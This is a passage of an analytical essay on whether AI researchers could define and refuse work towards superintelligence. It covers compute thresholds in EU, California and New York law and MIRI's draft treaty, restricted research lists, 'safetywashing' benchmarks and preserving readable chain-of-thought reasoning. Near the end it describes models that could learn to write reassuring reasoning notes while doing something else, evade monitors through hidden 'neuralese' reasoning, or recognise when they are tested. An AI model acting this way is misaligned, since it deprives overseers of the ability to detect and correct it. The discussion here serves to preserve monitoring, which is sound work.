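The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They sorted most experiments by risk, set precautions for each class, and continued to defer a few of the most dangerous. The NIH turned this approach into detailed rules in June 1976. DNA from primates, which seemed more likely to carry viruses that infect people, required a more secure laboratory than DNA from frogs or fish. The rules also required some experimenters to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A researcher could look up her experiment to find out what she needed to do before starting it.

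The meeting was less orderly than its reputation. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and that the scientists began to write guidelines only after lawyers raised the issue of liability. Not everyone followed the resulting rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted that it had cloned a rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. By then companies were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. Over the next few years the NIH relaxed most of its rules, as the feared accidents did not happen.

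Asilomar shows that a pause can end well if precautions can make the work safe enough. The scientists who oppose building mirror bacteria considered the two main precautions of the 1970s, weakened strains and secure laboratories, and concluded that neither would make this work safe enough, because a single escape might be irreversible.

### Which conditions hold for superintelligence

Several circumstances made it practical to call on researchers not to build mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium is a physical object that would take a team years of deliberate work to make. Nobody will produce one by accident while improving a drug, and evolution cannot turn an ordinary cell into one. Because the work is still years from completion, no laboratory has to abandon a nearly finished product. Few people have the necessary skills, so 38 signatories could include many of the leading experts, and a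 handful of funders could cut off much of the money. No industry depends on mirror cells, and mirror drugs can be made without them.

Superintelligence has almost none of these advantages. It would be software, and its definition is a matter of degree. People could argue about how far a system must outperform humans, and on how many tasks, just as they could argue about "some gas". Developers might also reach it without aiming for it, much as Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking because it became good at coding.

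It is harder to judge how far away superintelligence is. Zhu can list the parts of a mirror cell that nobody has made, but AI researchers have no agreed list of what separates today's models from superintelligence, and their forecasts range from a few years to many decades. Large companies are competing to employ the thousands of people with the relevant skills, and each step towards more general AI may be a product that a company can sell. Supporters of superintelligence also expect it to bring benefits, such as cures for diseases, that they doubt would come as quickly without it, so giving it up would seem a much greater loss to them than giving up mirror bacteria does to a chemist.

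One part of the mirror bacteria proposal does apply to AI. A researcher could refuse to join any project whose declared goal is superintelligence, just as a chemist could refuse to join a project to create mirror life. The people who signed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence have already named it as the thing not to build. But a company could stop calling its goal superintelligence without changing the work.

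The dispute over precursors would also be much worse for AI. A narrow ban on superintelligence would allow all five test tasks, since none of them would plainly produce it. A ban on everything that might contribute to superintelligence would probably rule out the faster training run in Task A, the exercises for coding agents in Task B and the cheaper training method in Task C, along with most other work on general-purpose AI. The claim that all AI capability work produces precursor knowledge is much easier to believe than the equivalent claim about biochemistry, which Evans and colleagues offered as an absurd extreme.

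Biologists who want to stop before anyone makes a complete mirror cell can at least debate whether to build a mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell needs and most ordinary research does not. AI researchers would need a similar intermediate step that they could recognize in advance and refuse to take without giving up the rest of their field. The size of a training run is the easiest candidate to measure.

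## Refusing training runs above a set size

Policy writers call a limit on the size of a training run a compute threshold. Such limits already appear in European and American law and in at least two draft treaties. They were meant for companies and governments, but a researcher could also adopt one and refuse to work on any run of more than, say, 10^25 arithmetic operations, whatever the model was for.

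### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text that its developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for the size of a run is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

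Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses two to predict the token, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of one version of Meta's Llama 3, therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24, floating-point operations (FLOP).

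Training compute is easier to miscalculate for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the smaller parameter count gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure for the model, 3 × 10^24. An engineer who used the larger count by mistake would get 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much.

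People also have to agree on which work to count. The European Union counts everything developers do to improve a model before release. This includes generating synthetic data (training text that another model writes), according to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act. California's law counts the original run and any later training but doesn't mention synthetic data, according to the text reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

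Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can raise the total substantially. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the Llama-sized example. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be just over 10^25 FLOP by the European count, but would stay at 6.3 × 10^24 if California's count excluded the synthetic data.

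### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to a number

The best-known request to stop large training runs set no numerical threshold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The more than 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter did not define "powerful".

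An engineer at another company would have struggled to apply the letter to her own work. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computing power its training had used, so she could compare her run only with the finished model's performance. The letter also allowed companies to keep refining existing systems, and a refined GPT-4 could well have been more powerful than the original. Andrew Ng, an AI pioneer who opposed the pause, said there was no realistic way to carry it out unless governments enforced it.

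Later that year, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a numerical limit instead of a comparison with GPT-4. The treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Training GPT-4 had taken more than 10^25 FLOP, so the treaty would have banned the model that the letter's signatories had used as their ceiling. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name.

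Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved them in writing. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. An international body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

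No legislature has gone that far. In the EU, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. A company can contest the presumption by showing what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission can also impose the same duties on the developer of a smaller model that turns out to be as capable.

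California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell officials about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York comes closest to a prohibition because these larger companies may not develop such a model without first filing a disclosure statement, though the statement only has to give details such as names, addresses, owners and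 contacts.

The table compares these lines. The second column shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need to reach each one. It extends a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who put the price of the 16 chips at about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training FLOP | Time on 16 H100 chips | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 hours | Regulation, in the treaty by Miotti |
| 10^22 | 1 week | Inspectors' approval and monitoring, in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
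| 10^24 | 2 years | A ban, in both drafts |
| 10^25 | 20 years | Extra duties in the EU |
| 10^26 | 200 years | Reporting and publication duties in California and New York |

An AI engineer who refused to work on a training run above 10^26 FLOP could cite state law to define a large run, but not to argue that anyone should refuse.

### Why a number is attractive

A company knows the approximate size of a large run before it starts, because it must reserve thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months. Scher and colleagues would require developers to report an estimate before training begins. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, and to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered and whether outsiders can check.

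Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but no one can confidently predict those before training, so they chose to limit computing power instead. They regard greater computing power as the main source of recent AI progress, which makes the size of a training run a reasonable stand-in for capability.

A threshold also leaves most ordinary work unaffected. Few hobbyists own 16 H100 chips, and those who do would need two years to reach 10^24. Because the thresholds are mostly factors of ten apart, a rough estimate is often good enough. An engineer whose estimate of a 4 × 10^25 run is off by half will still place it between the European and American thresholds.

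It's less clear that researchers would all choose the same number, since they could disagree about a size limit just as people could about Schelling's maximum size of bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually agree, in a 1974 treaty, to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording. But the two governments could negotiate the figure and write it down, while AI researchers who refuse work one by one would have to choose among 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 without an agreement. A public pledge naming one of these figures would mostly solve this problem. The American figure has the advantage that two states already define it in the same way.

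### How the number loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2.

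If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, a safety margin of M lasts ln M / ln g years. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may use up to 10^22 FLOP without permission and nobody may exceed 10^24, which leaves a hundredfold margin. At threefold progress a year, that margin lasts ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. After that, someone could, without telling anybody, train a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. Some later estimates of progress are closer to sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to about 2.6 years. These times are rough because the rates are averages, and a method that saves a lot of compute in a large run may save much less in a small one. Scher and colleagues hope to make the margin last longer by also restricting research into algorithms, which a private pledge about the size of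 runs would not do.

Meanwhile, ordinary models grow past the limit. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 had done so, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement. The number is almost certainly higher now. A researcher who adopted that limit in early 2023 would have been refusing to help build anything larger than the most advanced model in the world, but within two years she would have been refusing work on dozens of commercial products. Smaller runs also became more capable in that time, so more of the models that might have worried her would have fallen below her limit.

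A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow over time, and no single adjustment fixes both problems. Miotti expects governments to lower the treaty's thresholds as dangerous systems come to need less computing. California's officials have to recommend changes that keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier", which will mean raising the threshold if the largest runs keep growing. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as expert help with making a pathogen, should lower her limit over time, while someone worried about whatever the most advanced model of the day might do should raise it. California's legislators acknowledged the first worry when they wrote that smaller models behind the frontier might someday pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

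Developers can also improve a model a great deal after the main run, with little extra computing. This post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason through problems at length. The company reported that R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a well-known American mathematics competition, twice V3's share. Scher and colleagues put the total training computation at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. These rounded figures suggest that the whole gain took a third more computing, at most about 10^24 FLOP.

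The American laws count post-training toward a model's total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a run into stages. Including it makes no difference when the total stays below the threshold, as R1's did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate limit for fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 FLOP. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives that limit as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30 times the compute that the rounded figures imply for R1's additional training.

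Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, creates a bigger gap because the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of these answers takes only about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that would bring in an inspector under the MIRI draft. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered developers who spent at least $5 million on distillation, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law of March 2026 has no such clause.

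A model can give better answers if it computes for longer each time someone uses it. This computing doesn't count as training, so a company can make a system more capable without a larger training run. Scher and colleagues concede that reasoning models of this sort, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, are an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future.

A smaller training run can produce a more capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because it had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still better at most tasks. A researcher whose limit fell between the two would have refused to work on GPT-4.5 but helped with GPT-5, the more capable model. OpenAI has not published the amount of computing used for either model, so the comparison is uncertain.

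These objections weaken the threshold but don't make it useless. A company that discovers a more efficient method can also use it in its large runs, so the largest runs should often be the first to produce a new ability. Smaller developers may reproduce that ability later with less computing power. A size limit would therefore catch much of the work that first produces dangerous abilities, but much less of the later work that reproduces them.

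### Who takes part in a run?

A researcher who has chosen a size limit still needs a definition of which jobs count as working on the run. The laws don't provide one, because they assign duties to whoever trains the model, which in practice is a company rather than an individual employee. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models fall outside New York's definition.

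The widest definition of taking part in a training run would include everyone whose work the run depends on, even chip designers and power station staff, most of whom could not avoid contributing to some large run without changing careers. The narrowest would include only the people who configure and start the run. They are easy to identify, but there are few of them and the company can usually replace them. A workable definition might fall between these and include anyone who makes, adapts or operates something for a particular run and can find out roughly how large it is.

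Chip engineers could mostly continue their work under this definition. An engineer who designs a general-purpose AI chip serves thousands of customers, including hospitals and weather services. Her position would be different if she were connecting 50,000 chips in a data centre that a customer had ordered for one planned run.

The definition is harder to apply to people who supply training data. A mathematician who writes practice problems for an AI company, perhaps through a contractor, may never learn which model they will help train. The company can also use the same problems for years in runs of very different sizes. Under the definition, she takes part in a large run only if the client told her that the problems were for its next large model, although the data may contribute as much to the result as any engineer's code. She could instead refuse clients known to train very large models,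 but she would then be refusing all of a company's work, whatever the size of the run.

Evaluators test a model during or after training, and the company may stop if they find something alarming. If an evaluator refused, the run would be just as large, but one fewer person would be looking for dangers. Evaluation therefore shouldn't count as taking part in the run, unless the company uses the evaluator's questions or results to train the model further. Evaluators who object to such use could ask for contracts that forbid it.

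Refusing runs above a set size requires knowing how large a run is. The people who operate a run can estimate this without knowing the number of parameters, because they know how many chips it uses and for how long. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold and below the American one, and a modest error in the estimate of the chips' real speed would not change either result.

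People further from a training run know less about its size. Companies have grown secretive about how large their models are, and even informed outsiders can be badly wrong. GPT-4 was within a factor of ten of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 later exceeded it, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* claims that no current model exceeds the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above current runs. The reports that the American laws require won't help an employee much either, because companies don't have to publish them until they release a model, when the work is already finished.

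An employee who doesn't know a training run's size could ask, and treat a refusal to answer as a sign that the run is above her limit. She would sometimes turn down harmless work at a company that was only protecting a trade secret. But colleagues could all apply the same rule, and a manager could keep them on a small run by telling them its size. They would also need to ask how large the run is planned to be, since a company can extend it after it begins. California's definition covers computing that a developer "intends to use".

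### Two jobs on either side of the line

In Task A, the engineer who speeds up the data pipeline knows that the run is among the largest her company has attempted. At a leading AI company in 2026, such a run almost certainly uses more than 10^25 FLOP and probably more than 10^26. Her software will feed the run, so she is taking part in it. She can refuse under any of the thresholds without guessing what the model will be able to do, whereas a test based on purpose required her to guess.

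But the answer depends on how her manager presents the job. If he asks for a faster pipeline for general use across many projects, before the company has planned a run, the same code falls outside the definition. If her pledge named only a size, she would also have to refuse an equally large run for a model that forecasts the weather. California and New York avoid this by covering only models that developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks, and she could add the same condition to her pledge.

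The doctoral student's experiments in Task C are tiny. Eight H100 chips running for a month at 40% of full speed would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations. Miotti's treaty would regulate a run of that size, but none of the proposals would forbid it, and New York's law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The student can proceed, certain that his experiments are below the size he would have to refuse.

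His result could matter far more than the size of his experiments suggests. Halving the computing needed to reach a given standard would give every developer about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold yearly rate. A company that had promised to stay below 10^26 FLOP could then build a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10^26, without its engineers breaking their own pledges. A limit on run size would cover the work in Task A, but the work in Task C would gradually make that limit less effective. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some kinds of research, however little computing it uses.

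## Refusing named directions of AI research

A researcher could refuse to work on certain subjects, such as the cheaper training methods in Task C, rather than refusing large training runs. The fullest list of such subjects is in Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement, which would make some AI research illegal as well as limit training runs. MIRI has published two versions of the article, a broad one that is fairly clear and a narrower one that is much vaguer.

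### Two versions of Article VIII

The earlier version, *Article VIII*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The later version is in the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. Both restrict research that makes AI more capable and research that would help someone evade inspection, but they draw the boundaries differently.

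| Subject | Book version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to carry out | Only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements that would "significantly" raise general-purpose models' capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
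| Training outside large data centres | All distributed methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Distributed methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| AI chips | Better manufacturing, and faster or more efficient designs | The same |
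| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Exempt, unless they advance general abilities towards superintelligence |

The book version is easier to apply because it has few qualifications. An engineer who wants to make frontier models cheaper to train knows that any success, even a small one, would be covered. But the clauses also cover harmless work. Read literally, the ban on other kinds of AI would include a program that uses logical rules to plan bus timetables.

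The November version removes most of that excess. A team training a model to read X-rays and the author of the timetable program could both carry on. But researchers would have to predict how far their work will advance the whole field. Like "some gas", the words "significantly" and "dramatically" don't specify how much.

Small gains also add up, even when no single researcher makes a dramatic improvement. If ten researchers each find a way to cut the computing needed for training by 10%, and the savings combine, the total falls to 0.9^10, or about 35% of what it was. That is close to the threefold saving the field makes in an average year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

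The exemption for specific applications has a similar weakness. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation. A researcher applying the November version then could reasonably have called the transformer a translation project, although it later changed the whole field. Governments could close this gap by banning any method that also works well in an unrelated field, but nobody would know whether a method did until someone tried it there. Scher and colleagues also list "scientific discovery" among the specific applications, even though a system that made discoveries across many sciences would need very general abilities.

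Their commentary on the article is closer to the book version. In it, they explain that a ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, with no mention of significant or dramatic gains. A researcher trying to follow the spirit of the November version would therefore get different answers from the article and the commentary.

The clauses on chips are the sharpest in both versions. A chip designer asked to make a more efficient AI chip can tell that the clauses cover it without guessing whether it will lead to superintelligence. But she would have to refuse even if the chip's main benefit were saving electricity.

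### Who would rule on doubtful cases?

Under both versions, an international body would have a Research Controls division to interpret the article. It would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which they would have to prevent. It would also answer researchers' questions and change the categories as the technology changed. The rules would apply even to people who never run an experiment, since governments could not allow anyone to fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

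Article IX of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would add national agencies to explain the categories to researchers working near the boundary and take reports from people who made a restricted discovery by accident. International auditors could work inside projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", so the drafters evidently expected some cases to remain unclear even to specialists.

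The book version is worded more plainly, but it also needs such a body to decide which models are at the frontier and whether a new technique could improve them. The categories also go out of date. The book's notes give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, whose development doesn't fit neatly into the stages companies now use to build language models.

MIRI's researchers do not claim that their list is complete. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they support it only because progress would otherwise continue within the compute limits. They hope the restrictions will do almost no harm outside AI, but concede that restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. In a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher catalogued 28 ways of checking or encouraging compliance while remaining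 "agnostic" about which research to prohibit. One is to review research plans before work begins, although he adds that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also leaves the exact scope open.

These gaps matter more to someone who wants to refuse work now than to a government, which could set up the division and let it settle cases one at a time, as American reviewers now do for risky biology. Until then, an AI researcher has nobody to ask, and two colleagues who both promise to follow the November version could still disagree about whether it covers a particular project.

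### Nuclear secrets and cryptography

Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear secrecy as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with information about producing nuclear fuel and using it for power. Such information was secret unless officials released it, even if a private citizen had worked it out independently. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The doctrine controls who may share knowledge, whereas Article VIII would also prevent people from seeking it.

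The doctrine suited nuclear weapons because much of the important information was easy to recognize. A physicist who had measured how much uranium a bomb needs, or found a better way to separate uranium isotopes, could see why the result was sensitive. Some of these results also had few substitutes. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got discouraging results and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding the graphite measurement may have delayed them a good deal, though historians disagree about how much.

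The need for large facilities also reinforced secrecy. Even someone who knew how a bomb worked would need uranium or plutonium, which took enormous plants to produce. This mattered because the secrets did get out. Soviet spies obtained many of them, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Thirty years later, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine was constitutional. The article came out, but it wasn't enough to let a reader build a hydrogen bomb.

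Cryptography, the science of secret codes, had none of these physical obstacles. The United States treated it as a munition for most of the Cold War and required a licence to export it. Scher and colleagues list these controls as another precedent for containing research, though it is mostly a cautionary one. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year, an employee of the National Security Agency warned a professional society that presenting such work could break the export rules, but the researchers presented it anyway.

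In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad. Opponents of U.S. export controls on encryption printed restricted code in books and on T-shirts. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that the First Amendment protected source code as speech, and the government moved most commercial encryption to looser civilian controls. It lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

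Cryptographers generally knew when they were doing cryptography, so an unclear line was not why the controls failed. They failed partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could develop the methods and copy them for free. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption, and many researchers thought that weak encryption was the greater danger. People who believed the restricted work was good had no reason to avoid it, however clearly it was defined.

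AI research falls somewhere between cryptography and nuclear weapons research. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. In this respect AI resembles cryptography. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important ideas work much better at scale. A company therefore needs a large data centre to learn which ideas are valuable, somewhat as a bomb-maker needed a uranium plant.

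The number of people whose refusal would matter may also be small. David Luan, then head of an Amazon laboratory working on general AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. If he was right, refusals by a few dozen of them could seriously obstruct that development. But they would find it harder than the physicists or the cryptographers to recognize the work they ought to refuse. A technique that stops a training run from breaking down may help a language model and a weather model equally. If one researcher withholds it, another may reach the same result by a different route.

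### Safety research that improves capability

A list of forbidden subjects might also include research meant to make AI safer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the first. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including several who worked on safety, developed the modern method in 2017, partly because many human goals are hard to write as code.

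In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The company used the same method to make ChatGPT. The method helped the model refuse some harmful requests, but it also turned a program that continued text into a product that millions of people wanted. The book version of Article VIII would almost certainly have restricted the method, while the November version would have required the method's inventors to guess how large the improvement would be.

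One response is to measure whether a kind of safety work is really separate from general progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for common safety benchmarks. They first gave each of several dozen language models a score for general capability, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense:

capability score = w₁ × result on test 1 + w₂ × result on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × result on test 12

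The results are standardized so that hard and easy tests are comparable. The weights (w) come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. For the models trained to hold conversations, that single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. The researchers then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and –100% means they are exactly reversed. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

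| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
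| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | –49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinions | –66.8% |

Tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks in the table were largely measuring general capability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. By contrast, more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, so a researcher who reduced it was probably not just making the model more capable.

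The study suggests a rule that safety researchers should avoid projects whose main aim is a higher score on a benchmark that tracks capability. A researcher could look up the benchmark's correlation with capability before starting, a check that the November version of Article VIII doesn't offer. The rule would also be better than intuition, because Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability.

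But nobody can tell from a correlation across many models what a particular project will do. Someone might find a way to correct a model's misconceptions without improving its mathematics, even though the two usually improve together. The figures also describe models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and would need recalculating for those of 2026. That has become harder because, as Scher notes, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their results are a less reliable guide to how they behave elsewhere.

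Benchmarks are less helpful for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope it will let them detect deceptive models, but understanding how a model works can also help people improve it. In 2022, a Stanford-led team designing an alternative to the transformer used small exercises to find out what earlier alternatives lacked. One exercise was based on a copying mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied. The Anthropic researchers had no obvious reason to refuse to study the mechanism, and a ban on all interpretability research that might help improve models would stop much of the field.

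### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A more promising approach is to single out one kind of work, as the flu researchers did in 2012. Reasoning models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back as they go. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a difficult maths problem. Developers can read these steps, or have another program check them, to catch a model planning something harmful.

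AI researchers could make the notes less useful in two main ways. They could design a model that passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without putting them into words, which researchers call neuralese. Or they could reward a model for notes that look harmless, which may teach it to write reassuring notes while doing something else. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives changes to a model's design and to its training rewards as examples of how developers could lose readable reasoning.

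The first prominent appeal to preserve readable reasoning was very mild. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described such reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety, but recommended only that developers consider how their decisions would affect people's ability to monitor it. Its authors came from most of the leading American AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and several research groups, and included Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who lead research at OpenAI. In January 2026 the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, went slightly further. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advised developers, "all else equal", not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

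In September 2026 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, explains that the design sends an intermediate result back through the model several times before the model writes the next token. If the report is accurate, OpenAI went ahead with a kind of design its own research leaders had warned about a year earlier, but it would not have broken the 2025 recommendation, because a company can consider a risk and then accept it.

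Opponents of such designs have since argued about how to word a ban. Some contributors to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would let a company use a finished model internally only if tests showed that it could not carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. This wording would allow any design that people could still monitor, but the company would be testing the model after paying to train it, when it would have a strong incentive to interpret the results favourably. Others would ban the design itself. One contributor thought the term "neuralese" was too vague for binding rules, while another pointed out that the most worrying designs have a precise mathematical definition.

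That definition depends on how much reasoning a model can do between one readable output and the next. An ordinary language model runs through a fixed stack of layers once for each token it writes. If it has 100 layers, its longest hidden chain of calculation is about 100 layers. If the model loops through the stack eight times before writing, the limit rises to about 800. If it passes its internal numbers forward for 1,000 steps without writing anything readable, the limit rises to about 100,000 and grows with every further step.

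Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this kind, called opaque serial depth, which counts operations more finely than this example does. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report this measure for their most capable general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, and let outsiders check the figures. Companies would also publish the results of monitoring tests and a policy on designs that permit more hidden reasoning. The proposal asks for disclosure rather than a ban, but it would help an employee who wanted to refuse, because she could find out what her company was building and what it had promised.

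A researcher could already adopt a rule against helping to build general-purpose models that loop their internal calculations or pass them on without turning them into words. Her colleagues would probably interpret the rule the same way, and the people who write the model's code could check whether it applied. The rule depends on whether a design does this, so there is no numerical threshold to dispute. A second rule could cover training. The researcher in Task B could easily apply it by refusing to write exercises whose automatic check rewards the model for how its reasoning looks instead of how good its solution is.

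These rules would permit most AI research, but they miss much of the danger. A model with readable reasoning could still help someone attack a computer network. Ordinary models can also do more unwritten reasoning as they grow, and their written reasoning may become harder to follow even if nobody intends it. Redwood Research adds that several copies of a model might exchange internal information in ways that barely change the measured depth. The rules would therefore protect one way of noticing dangerous behaviour but still allow models to become more capable of it.

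### A cheaper training method and an accidental discovery

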